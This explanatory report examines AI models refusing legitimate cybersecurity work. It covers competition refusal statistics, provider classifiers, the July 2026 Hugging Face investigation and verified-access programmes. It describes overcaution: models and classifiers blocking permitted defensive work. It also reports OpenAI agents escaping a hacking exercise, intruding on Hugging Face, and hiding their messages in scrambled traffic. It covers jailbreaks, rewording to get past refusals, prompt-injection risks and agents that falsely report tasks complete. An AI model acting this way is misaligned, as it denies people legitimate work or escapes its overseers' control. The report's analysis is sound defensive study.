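| With signs of authorisation | 130 | 21.8% |
| The same requests with those signs removed | 130 | 13.7% |
| Without signs of authorisation | 2,260 | 11.6% |
| With attack vocabulary and signs of authorisation | 10 | 50.0% |
| System hardening | not stated | 43.8% |
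| Malware analysis | not stated | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | not stated | 22.7% |
| Incident response | not stated | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | not stated | 0% |

The approximate numbers are calculated from the published percentages and the total of 291 refusals. System hardening had the highest refusal rate of any task, though it is among the most defensive kinds of security work. It means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack.

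### How reliable the counts are

Three of the researchers checked the software's refusal labels by reading 200 answers. They judged 35% to be refusals, while the software flagged 50%, and their labels matched on 80%. About 35 of the software's 100 flags were therefore false alarms, and it missed about five refusals.

Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their refusal rates as upper bounds, but this isn't certain. They call the 200 answers a random sample, but the software flagged half of them and only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample must have heavily overrepresented flagged answers. If it was half flagged and half unflagged answers, the number of refusals the software missed in the full set would roughly equal the number of false alarms, and the true overall rate would still be about 12%.

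Labelling errors are a bigger problem for the comparison between tasks. The software searched for phrases including "potentially malicious", so it would have counted a helpful answer that described a file that way as a refusal. Such answers are especially likely in malware analysis, so the 34.3% is probably too high.

It is also unclear whether the 12.2% refusal rate includes vague answers. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and writes that counting unhelpful, watered-down answers would raise the rate. But according to the paper, the 12.2% already includes them.

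The software gave each request the first task label that fitted, checking for malware analysis first and log analysis last. A request about traces of malware in a log therefore counted as malware analysis, and the 0% refusal rate for log analysis covers only requests that mentioned no malware, exploits, breaches, passwords or firewalls. The refusal rates for individual tasks may also be based on very few requests, since 43.8% could be seven refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

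The authorisation label is also loose. Its list of terms includes "our network", "competition" and "defender", so a question about Microsoft Defender, the Windows antivirus program, would count as a sign of authorisation.

The study is good evidence that these models refused a substantial number of legitimate requests. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result, so the study doesn't show how much the refusals hurt any team's defence.

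### Why keywords raise refusals but predict them poorly

The models refused requests with attack vocabulary 2.72 times as often as other requests. The two groups contained different requests, although Campbell and colleagues describe them as equivalent in meaning. The students who used attack vocabulary may also have asked for riskier things. To isolate the effect of a word, the researchers would have had to send each request twice, once with the word and once without. They did this only for the signs of authorisation, keeping the attack vocabulary in place.

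The researchers also trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen accepted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Prediction from attack vocabulary and signs of authorisation together reached an AUC of only 0.572, while prediction from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, reached 0.827.

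Attack keywords predict refusals poorly because they are rare. Only about 36 of the 291 refused requests contained one, so a program that relied on these words would miss nearly nine out of ten refusals. It would also wrongly predict a refusal for the 80 or so requests that contained such a word and were answered. Although requests with these words were refused almost three times as often, the words alone would give an AUC of about 0.54.

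Refused requests also tended to resemble each other. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an accepted one. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to a request's similarity to harmful content rather than to a list of forbidden words, though they acknowledge that they don't know what the models had learned to avoid. Their conclusion fits the data better than the explanation in Campbell's blog post, which is that surface vocabulary causes the refusals.

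A provider therefore can't solve the problem by removing a few words from a blocklist, and a defender who replaces "exploit" with a milder word may still get a refusal.

### Why permission didn't help

Students who mentioned their authorisation got more refusals than those who didn't. When the researchers had these requests rewritten without the mention, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or by about ten refusals. This is the study's best evidence that the wording itself mattered, but it is fairly weak because a model can answer a request it refused a minute earlier, and the paper doesn't report any test of sending the original wording again.

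In the paper's example, a student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, for a "competition try-out". Llama refused, but it helped with a rewritten request that described the event as a "challenge". The new wording still described a contest, so the rewrite removed little of the context. The student had a legitimate purpose, but the tool itself is for attacking, so a model that refused it wasn't simply confused by vocabulary.

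Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. People rarely mention that they have permission to do something harmless, so the mention may alert the model that the task is sensitive. Alternatively, the model may have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards and often include a false claim to be a security researcher. The study can't separate these explanations. One test would be to replace the claim of permission with a warning that the task is delicate. If refusals rose by as much as they did with the claim, the first explanation would look more likely.

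A bare claim of permission is weak evidence that the user has it, because an attacker can type the same sentence. A model should count the claim in the user's favour only if defenders make such claims more often than attackers do. In the competition, every student had permission, but only about one request in 20 contained any sign of it. If attackers claim permission more often than that, a model should treat the claim as slight evidence that the user is an attacker.

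Models can also be too trusting. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, forged approvals got most malicious log entries past the undefended model. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 seemed somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request appear legitimate. Training a model to believe every claim of authorisation would help the students, but it would also help anyone who lied about being authorised.

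Campbell and colleagues want systems to check authorisation, as security teams already do with roles and permissions. An AI provider would have to verify identity outside the conversation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes judging the requested work by its possible contribution to an attack, its risk, its value to defenders, how often legitimate users ask for it and its technical complexity. A student asking for help with firewall settings would then not need to mention the competition. This approach can't fully replace identity checks, because it wouldn't settle requests for dangerous work that only some people have permission to do.

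### Current models

Recent Anthropic models rarely refuse permitted security work in the company's own tests. For the September system card, Anthropic gave several models 61 malicious tasks and 61 permitted ones, such as running network reconnaissance tools and analysing penetration test output. Each model worked as a coding agent and attempted every task ten times.

| Model | Helped with permitted tasks | Refused malicious tasks |
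|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

These models failed to help with 0.3% to 3.1% of permitted tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the students' requests. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Anthropic chose its own tasks, and students under attack may word their requests less carefully. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the competition requests on current models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and handles unsafe ones better, but this claim is about requests in general.

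Anthropic's test also left out the safety classifiers that customers encounter. Anthropic says it sets the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign, and considers any blocks on such work likely to be false positives.

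Defenders ran into such blocks. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had handed routine incident-response, detection and forensic tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Safeguards on commercial models also obstructed Hugging Face's investigation of a real intrusion in July 2026.

Later classifiers interfere less. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reports Anthropic's claim that the classifiers on Opus 5 trigger 85% less often. The post also reports a fall from 42% to 5% on the FrontierBench benchmark. According to the September system card, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 but still more than Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% with Fable 5.2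 in early testing.

These reductions don't show how much legitimate work the classifiers still block. A 60% reduction would leave 4% of requests blocked if the earlier rate was 10%, but 20% if it was 50%. Fable 5.2 also still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation by design for all users, including those authorised to do this work.

For these newer models, the main obstacle has probably shifted from the model's own refusals to the classifiers around it. When they block a request to Fable, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead.

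### When nobody is there to rephrase

A student who gets a refusal can reword the question, try another model or do the work by hand. An unattended agent has such alternatives only if its developers have provided them. Campbell and colleagues warn that such an agent may fail silently, reporting the task complete while leaving a system exposed. They tested single exchanges, not agents, so this warning is a prediction rather than a finding.

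Suppose an agent responds to a break-in at night. It has to lock a stolen account, analyse the malware left on a server and block the address that the malware contacts. If the model refuses to analyse the malware, the agent won't find the address to block, and the malware will stay in contact with its operator. The agent may still lock the account and report that the incident is over, which gives an analyst who reads the report in the morning no reason to look again.

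Refusals add up over a long task, as a detector's false alarms do. Mythos 5.1 had a 1.6% failure rate on permitted tasks. If it refused at that rate on every step, about 38% of 30-step investigations would meet at least one refusal. The real risk per step may be much lower, because Anthropic measured the rate over whole tasks. But a single refusal takes a person only a minute or two to deal with, while an agent may lose the one result that the remaining steps depend on.

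Developers often begin an agent's instructions by saying it is an authorised security agent. Campbell and colleagues suspect that this statement could make refusals more likely, although they studied such statements in users' requests, not in standing instructions. A team can easily check the effect by running its own agent on old incidents with and without the statement.

A model that refuses a request will often refuse it again, as the SecAlign models did, so automatic retries are not enough. An agent could keep rewording the request until the model accepts it, but attackers do this too, and a provider may not be able to tell the agent from an attacker. As with a malware scanner's refusal, the software should record the step as not done, escalate it, and prevent the agent from marking the task complete.

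The software should also record when a fallback model has answered. An older model may miss something in the malware that the newer one would have found, and its report can be worded just as confidently. Where possible, the software can check the result directly, for example by testing whether the server can still reach the malware's address before closing the incident.

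## The Hugging Face investigation of July 2026

Hugging Face's security team had its requests blocked while investigating a real intrusion. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a hacking exercise and entered Hugging Face's systems through the software that processes uploaded datasets. The team didn't yet know whose agents they were, and had to work out what the agents had done and which passwords and keys they had taken.

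### More than 17,000 actions to explain

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, AI alerted the company to the intrusion. Hugging Face uses a language model, which it doesn't name, to triage the records from its security tools, and it discovered the intrusion by connecting several of the resulting signals.

The alarm came late. The attack began on 9 July and ended on 13 July, after the team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the system rated them too low and didn't combine them. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, explains in an article for SANS that each early probe was too minor to trigger an escalation. By noze's daily counts, about two thirds of the recorded actions took place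 over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

The team recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into roughly 6,280 clusters. The company's explanation of their source, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), is that the agents had run the attack from a hijacked sandbox at another company, and the team retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while stopping the intrusion. It then compared those logs with its own.

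Most of the actions failed, and the few that succeeded were hard to find among them. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's judgement that it was impractical to reconstruct the attack by hand.

Some of the evidence was also misleading. Hugging Face mentions "decoy activity" without describing it. Lee writes that the records contained the agents' monologues and test code that looked like rootkits, malware that hides deep in a system to keep control of it. Lee thinks the agents left this false evidence unintentionally, so "decoy" may be the wrong word. The team couldn't tell the test code from real rootkits and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

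Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, noticed that the agents had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the action. An analyst or model that missed this would have reported damage that never happened.

### The blocked requests

The team first tried commercial models over the internet. It submitted large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and data from the command-and-control channel, which an attacker uses to send orders to hijacked machines and receive the results. The providers' guardrails blocked these requests because, according to Hugging Face, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

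An investigator can't reword an attacker's commands the way the students in the cyber defence competition could reword a refused question, because the exact commands are the evidence. The number of requests makes the problem worse. If the team had sent one request per cluster and the provider had blocked only 5% of the requests, about 314 clusters would have remained unexplained, and any of them could have contained a stolen key.

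The disclosure doesn't name the commercial models, but Hugging Face's technical report of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a passage saying that the models "refused a large part of that work". The disclosure refers to "providers" in the plural, so the team may also have tried another company's models.

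It is not known whether safety classifiers or the models' own refusals stopped the work. The disclosure's phrase "blocked by the providers' safety guardrails" suggests classifiers. The word "refused" suggests the models themselves, but people often use it for both. The error messages would probably show which it was, but the disclosure doesn't include any.

Some indirect evidence points to classifiers. Anthropic had re-released Fable 5 on 30 June with stronger cyber safeguards, and warned that "a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier", as The Stack reported. A request containing a captured exploit doesn't meet that standard. Anthropic's safeguards had also blocked much milder requests. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code in April about new settings in Git, a common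 programming tool, and getting an automatic error message instead of an answer.

But Fable's classifier usually passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead of ending the conversation. If that happened here, the work would have stopped only if Opus also refused or a second classifier blocked the request. This would fit the report's mention of both models, but it is only a guess.

The remedy depends on the answer, because a provider can relax a separate classifier for a customer it trusts, but doing so would not remove a refusal the model learned in training.

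### GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. According to noze, the team used a quantised version from NVIDIA (2026), which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory.

GLM-5.2 was capable but not the best model available. CAISI judged it to be probably the strongest open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported a more favourable view from the security company Graphistry, which called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work.

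Agents running on GLM-5.2 read the whole log of the attack. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the attacker had touched, and collected indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses and file names that can reveal the same attacker elsewhere. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours, compared with the days that manual work usually takes. A commercial model might have been just as fast if it had accepted the requests.

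Self-hosting also let the team analyze the log, which referred to stolen credentials, without sending copies of any to an outside provider. Hugging Face says that no attacker data and none of these credentials left its environment. This can be true only of the work with GLM-5.2. The team's first requests had to reach an outside provider before it could block them, so they must have sent some attacker data outside. Hugging Face doesn't say whether that data included any credentials.

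### Decoding the hidden traffic

The agents had compressed many of their messages, scrambled them with a key and split them into pieces. They sent the messages through ordinary public websites, which security tools tend to trust. GLM-5.2 helped the team unscramble and read most of the messages.

According to noze, a plain search of the logs had found only 25% of the secrets, and decoding found four times as many. These figures are consistent if the 25% is a share of what decoding found, in which case they exclude any secrets in the messages that the team never managed to read.

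The plain search had found only a quarter of the secrets. An attacker can use a stolen credential until someone cancels it, so stopping at the plain search could have let the attacker back in. Hugging Face had also begun replacing credentials as a precaution, which might have covered some of the ones the search missed. But a company can't replace every credential at once, and with a list of the stolen ones it can replace those first.

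### Hostile text on a private machine

A model on a company's own machines can still be misled by the text it reads. This log was especially risky because part of it came from a machine the attacker had controlled. The monologues that Lee mentions are also risky because a model could mistake another model's notes to itself about what to do next for its own plan, even if nobody meant to mislead it. One of OpenAI's agents had already taken another agent's "GO" as permission to attack.

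Decoding adds a further risk. An instruction embedded in scrambled log data becomes readable only after decoding, so an injection detector has to scan the decoded text as well as the original log.

A team that leaves a commercial provider also loses any injection detectors the provider runs, and open-weight models can be easier to mislead, as PromptArmor found with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That finding doesn't show how well GLM-5.2 would resist injection. Axios reported that hackers were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak, but a model that users can easily jailbreak can still ignore instructions in a log.

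Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't describe any protection against text that might steer the analysis agents, or report any attempt to steer them. Neither noze nor Forlini mentions such a protection in writing about the technical report.

Some of the team's methods would have helped anyway. The team compared the attacker's logs with records from its own platform, so a false entry about an action on that platform might have stood out. It also ran checks without a language model, so embedded text couldn't steer them. According to noze, the team used network records to rule out a bulk copy of an internal database, and digital fingerprints to confirm that nobody had altered the company's published software.

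The precautions for running hostile samples barely hinder the work here, because an agent that reconstructs an attack needs no passwords or internet connection. Its machine should also be separate from the systems under investigation, because an attacker who still has access to those systems might read the team's findings or alter the evidence.

### Would advance approval have prevented the block?

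Reuters asked Anthropic and OpenAI whether their safeguards were hindering security work. Anthropic did not immediately respond, Soni and Singh reported on 22 July. OpenAI referred to its blog post about the incident, where it announced that it had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security work and urged other defenders to apply (OpenAI, 2026).

This came after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and its analysis. It also wouldn't have changed Anthropic's safeguards on Opus and Fable. Anthropic had its own programme, and the error message Helton received in April linked to the application form. Hugging Face doesn't say in its disclosure whether it had applied.

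PromptArmor considers it unclear whether approval under such programmes would have solved the problem, because they often relax the safeguards on only some of a provider's models. An approved team might have been able to use Opus for this work but not Fable. If the models' training caused some of the refusals, approval might not have prevented those. Approval also would not have kept the attacker's data inside the company.

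Commentators drew different lessons from the incident. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that defenders are at a disadvantage if safeguards restrict them while attackers can still get capable models. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued that American models shouldn't be limited on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, opposed simply removing the guardrails and wanted providers to control which users get which capabilities.

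Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made the strongest case for open models. He said that a team in the middle of an incident can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face is built around open models, so it benefits from this argument. Delangue also claimed that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but Papadatos, a critic, called that claim overstated (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). The same article adds that a provider can fix a flaw in a closed model, but nobody can recall open weights once they are released.

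The incident supports the complaint that defenders get blocked more than it supports the claim that attackers have equally good models. The attack came from OpenAI's own models, including an unreleased one, which were running without the usual safety classifiers for a test. Criminals couldn't rent that combination. When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it had assumed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Hugging Face was more cautious than some of its supporters, and wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

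### Choosing an analysis model before an incident

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable, vetted model ready to run on their own infrastructure before an attack happens. Lee agrees, and thinks a provider's process for granting exceptions can't replace a tested model as a fallback.

A fallback is also useful if a commercial model becomes unavailable for other reasons. Lawfare reports that US export controls led Anthropic to cut off all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A downloaded model would keep working, and it behaves the same way in an emergency as it did in the test. Its successor may behave differently, so a team that upgrades needs to test again. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so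 good at exploiting security flaws.

The best test material is probably the log of an old incident that the team understands. The team can see whether the model accepts real exploit code, finds the stolen credentials and separates failed actions from successful ones. The team can also add a harmless instruction to a copy of the log, such as a request to praise someone's cat, and check whether the model follows it.

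The team should run the test on the hardware it would use in an emergency. Hugging Face had suitable servers and people who knew how to run large models, which many companies lack. In the comments on its disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for a company with little equipment. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four "sparks", apparently NVIDIA's small desktop computers. That setup might be affordable, but a team would need to time it on thousands of log entries before relying on it to keep up with an attack.

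## Access programmes for verified security professionals

Hugging Face received special access to OpenAI's models only after it had finished analysing the attack. Anthropic runs a similar access programme. These programmes exist because the same request can serve defence or attack, which is known as the dual-use problem. Both companies therefore check the person or organisation as well as the request, and relax some safeguards for those who pass.

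### The same request from different people

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to a request for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The demonstration could help a defender confirm that a patch works or help an attacker break into sites that haven't installed it. With ordinary safeguards, either the request was blocked or GPT-5.5 offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the demonstration and tried it on a test server.

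The user then asked for the exploit to be run against a live website. GPT-5.5 declined even for the verified defender, but a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, prepared the attack and tested it locally. The request gave only the site's address and no evidence that the user had permission to test it, so GPT-5.5-Cyber's compliance depended on OpenAI's earlier check of the user.

OpenAI writes that wider access requires more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. A passport or company registration mainly helps establish who the user is. AWS makes customers of its Security Agent prove they own a site before the agent tests it, although Fan found a way around that check. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programme pages describe no such check on each target. The programmes rely largely on users' promises to do only authorised work,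 backed by monitoring and the threat of losing access.

An identity check is still much better evidence than a claim of permission in a prompt, because faking an identity takes effort and a provider can revoke a verified person's access if they misuse it.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic launched its programme in April 2026 with a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes how that version divided blocked work into two groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, have little or no defensive purpose and remained blocked even for approved users. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, were blocked by default, but defenders could apply to have the blocks lifted.

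Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three tiers that replaced this arrangement in October:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, building exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, to test them |
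| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Any Claude user can review code, patch known flaws and triage security alerts without joining Anthropic's verification programme. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) adds threat modelling and searching one's own source code for vulnerabilities to that list, but warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. A team whose agents read malware all day will therefore probably want at least Defense Access.

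The tiers cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so an approved team that keeps using Fable shouldn't expect fewer blocks. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. It also warns approved users that they may still run into refusals and blocks on permitted work.

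Individuals must show a government photo ID, and organisations must verify their business. For Defense Access, an organisation must also confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and that it replaces its API keys, the passwords programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the authentication must resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer be allowed.

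Red Team Access also requires company-controlled devices, background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic. A company's own testing team must show evidence of its skills and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in the programme to look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for their internal work without data retention. Anthropic also plans a service that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

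Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security company needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to customers. In a managed service, its staff operate Claude and review the work before the customer receives it. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, which could give unverified people access to a model with reduced safeguards.

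### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak Access, is slightly older than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, for users who need to develop exploits or run advanced tests.

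OpenAI measured the difference with advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference because the model itself refused nearly everything. This supports the suspicion that approval might not have been enough for Hugging Face if the refusals came from the models' training.

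Blue isn't intended for these requests, so the 2.0% doesn't mean it is useless. OpenAI published no equivalent figure for malware analysis or incident response, which would matter more to most defenders. The test measured how often a model completed a request, not how good its work was. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

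According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but the newest models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, still have their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. A malware analyst with Blue may therefore have to choose between the best model and an older one that refuses less often.

The two programmes have much in common, but they differ on several conditions:

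| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Three | Two, plus separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| What approval changes | Safeguards on general models | Safeguards on general models, and in Red also access to specially trained ones |
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Blue only, with a few exceptions |
| Account security | Phishing-resistant authentication in the upper tiers, and in all tiers from 15 December | A physical security key for individuals, and single sign-on for organisations with Red |
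| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Zero retention isn't automatic and needs separate approval |
| Work for customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Excluded from ordinary access, but possible through a partner programme |
| US government review | Every applicant for the top tier | None described |

OpenAI's partner programme lets large security companies build its models into the products and services they offer customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among these companies.

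OpenAI has also changed what it allows verified users to do. In May, it wrote that safeguards would continue to block credential theft, even for verified users. In August, it showed GPT-5.6-Cyber agreeing to write a tool that extracts protected browser data without triggering the computer's usual permission prompts, a request that GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused. Authorised testers may need such a tool, but thieves could use it too, so the top tier depends heavily on the identity check.

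### Getting access before an attack

Two days is a long time to wait during an intrusion, even if it is fast for a decision on an application. In most organisations, approval also doesn't take effect automatically. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that an administrator has to enable access for particular users or projects, and that a change can take up to about 15 minutes to apply. Anyone who signs in to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through ChatGPT also has to turn on a switch before making a request.

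Anthropic's user limits could also cause a team to lose its special access during an attack if it adds colleagues to help. On the developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose special access until the number falls.

Verification can go wrong. Under the earlier version of its programme, Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply. A team can guard against such problems by regularly testing its access on an old incident, as it would test an open-weight fallback.

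### How the dispute developed

The complaints in April concerned models such as Claude Opus 4.7. AppSec Santa (2026) includes a fairly favourable account of the new programme by a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. Two weeks after the programme's launch, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders. OpenAI had previously criticised Anthropic for limiting access to Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in AppSec Santa.

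CyberScoop reports that, in the June dispute over Fable 5, Amazon and a security researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model within days of its release. The US Commerce Department then imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut the model off for everyone. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) presents the shutdown as an example of the dual-use dilemma, because Fable 5 was built to help with advanced security work.

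In *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, Stan (2026) reports that about 100 security leaders demanded that the government reverse the ban on Fable 5, arguing that it disarmed defenders while China's GLM-5.2 filled the gap. Their letter is strong evidence that defenders valued the model, but they were protesting the loss of Fable altogether, so it doesn't show that they opposed Anthropic's classifiers.

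*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocked the jailbreak that led to the export controls. That figure covers one technique and does not measure how much legitimate work the classifier also blocked. Anthropic has since proposed a shared scale for how serious a jailbreak is, which could help a government distinguish a jailbreak that gives attackers real help from one that only embarrasses the developer.

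After the Hugging Face investigation in July, the debate shifted towards verified defenders who still couldn't do their work. Professionals quoted in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) complained that, even after verification, the same request could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said refusals to build exploits hurt defenders because it is almost impossible to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. The flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration.

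Some researchers have moved this work to open-weight models. Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, thinks that providers' policies push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, says colleagues use commercial models mainly for reverse engineering. They look for vulnerabilities and build exploits on local systems so that the material stays under the company's control. An unknown vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, and a leak could let criminals use it before a patch exists. Verification doesn't address this reason to work locally, and a programme that requires data retention may strengthen it.

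### Why providers don't trust everyone who asks

The best argument for restrictions is that criminals and spies already use commercial models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and changed it until the products no longer detected it. A verified tester might request similar work, since an authorised test may include checking whether defences notice new malware.

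The report also describes a criminal who claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties (payments for reporting vulnerabilities) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they were extorting. If that is true, a record of bounties proves skill but not honesty. Bug bounty hunters can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, so a provider still needs to watch what they do after approval.

Stolen accounts are another reason for strict conditions. Members of a loose criminal group stole API keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Under Anthropic's current rules for approved defenders, that key would have expired within seven days. Even seven days gives attackers plenty of time. In another attack, the group used a single stolen token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The December ban on long-lived keys therefore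 seems well justified.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and points to their safeguards as a reason. The safeguards probably helped, but attackers also had less time to use Fable and could already do a great deal with older models. Anthropic also cannot count misuse it failed to detect. The cases on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus show that some attacks get past safeguards, but that a provider can find the operators and cut them off, which nobody can do when someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine.

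### Who bears the cost

Strict verification is harder on honest independent researchers than on large companies. Individuals can't get Red Team Access, so Anthropic's programme won't unblock their penetration tests, however skilled they are. A small testing firm can qualify more easily if it has recent public credit for reporting a vulnerability. Without this or similar proof, it needs a business registration at least one year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, which rules out many people who work alone.

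OpenAI creates similar obstacles by requiring individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and by not offering the programme in every region. It has committed $1 billion to its security programme, mainly for defenders with few resources, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. The money could help a hospital or small charity that can't afford the tools, though ineligible researchers would still be excluded.

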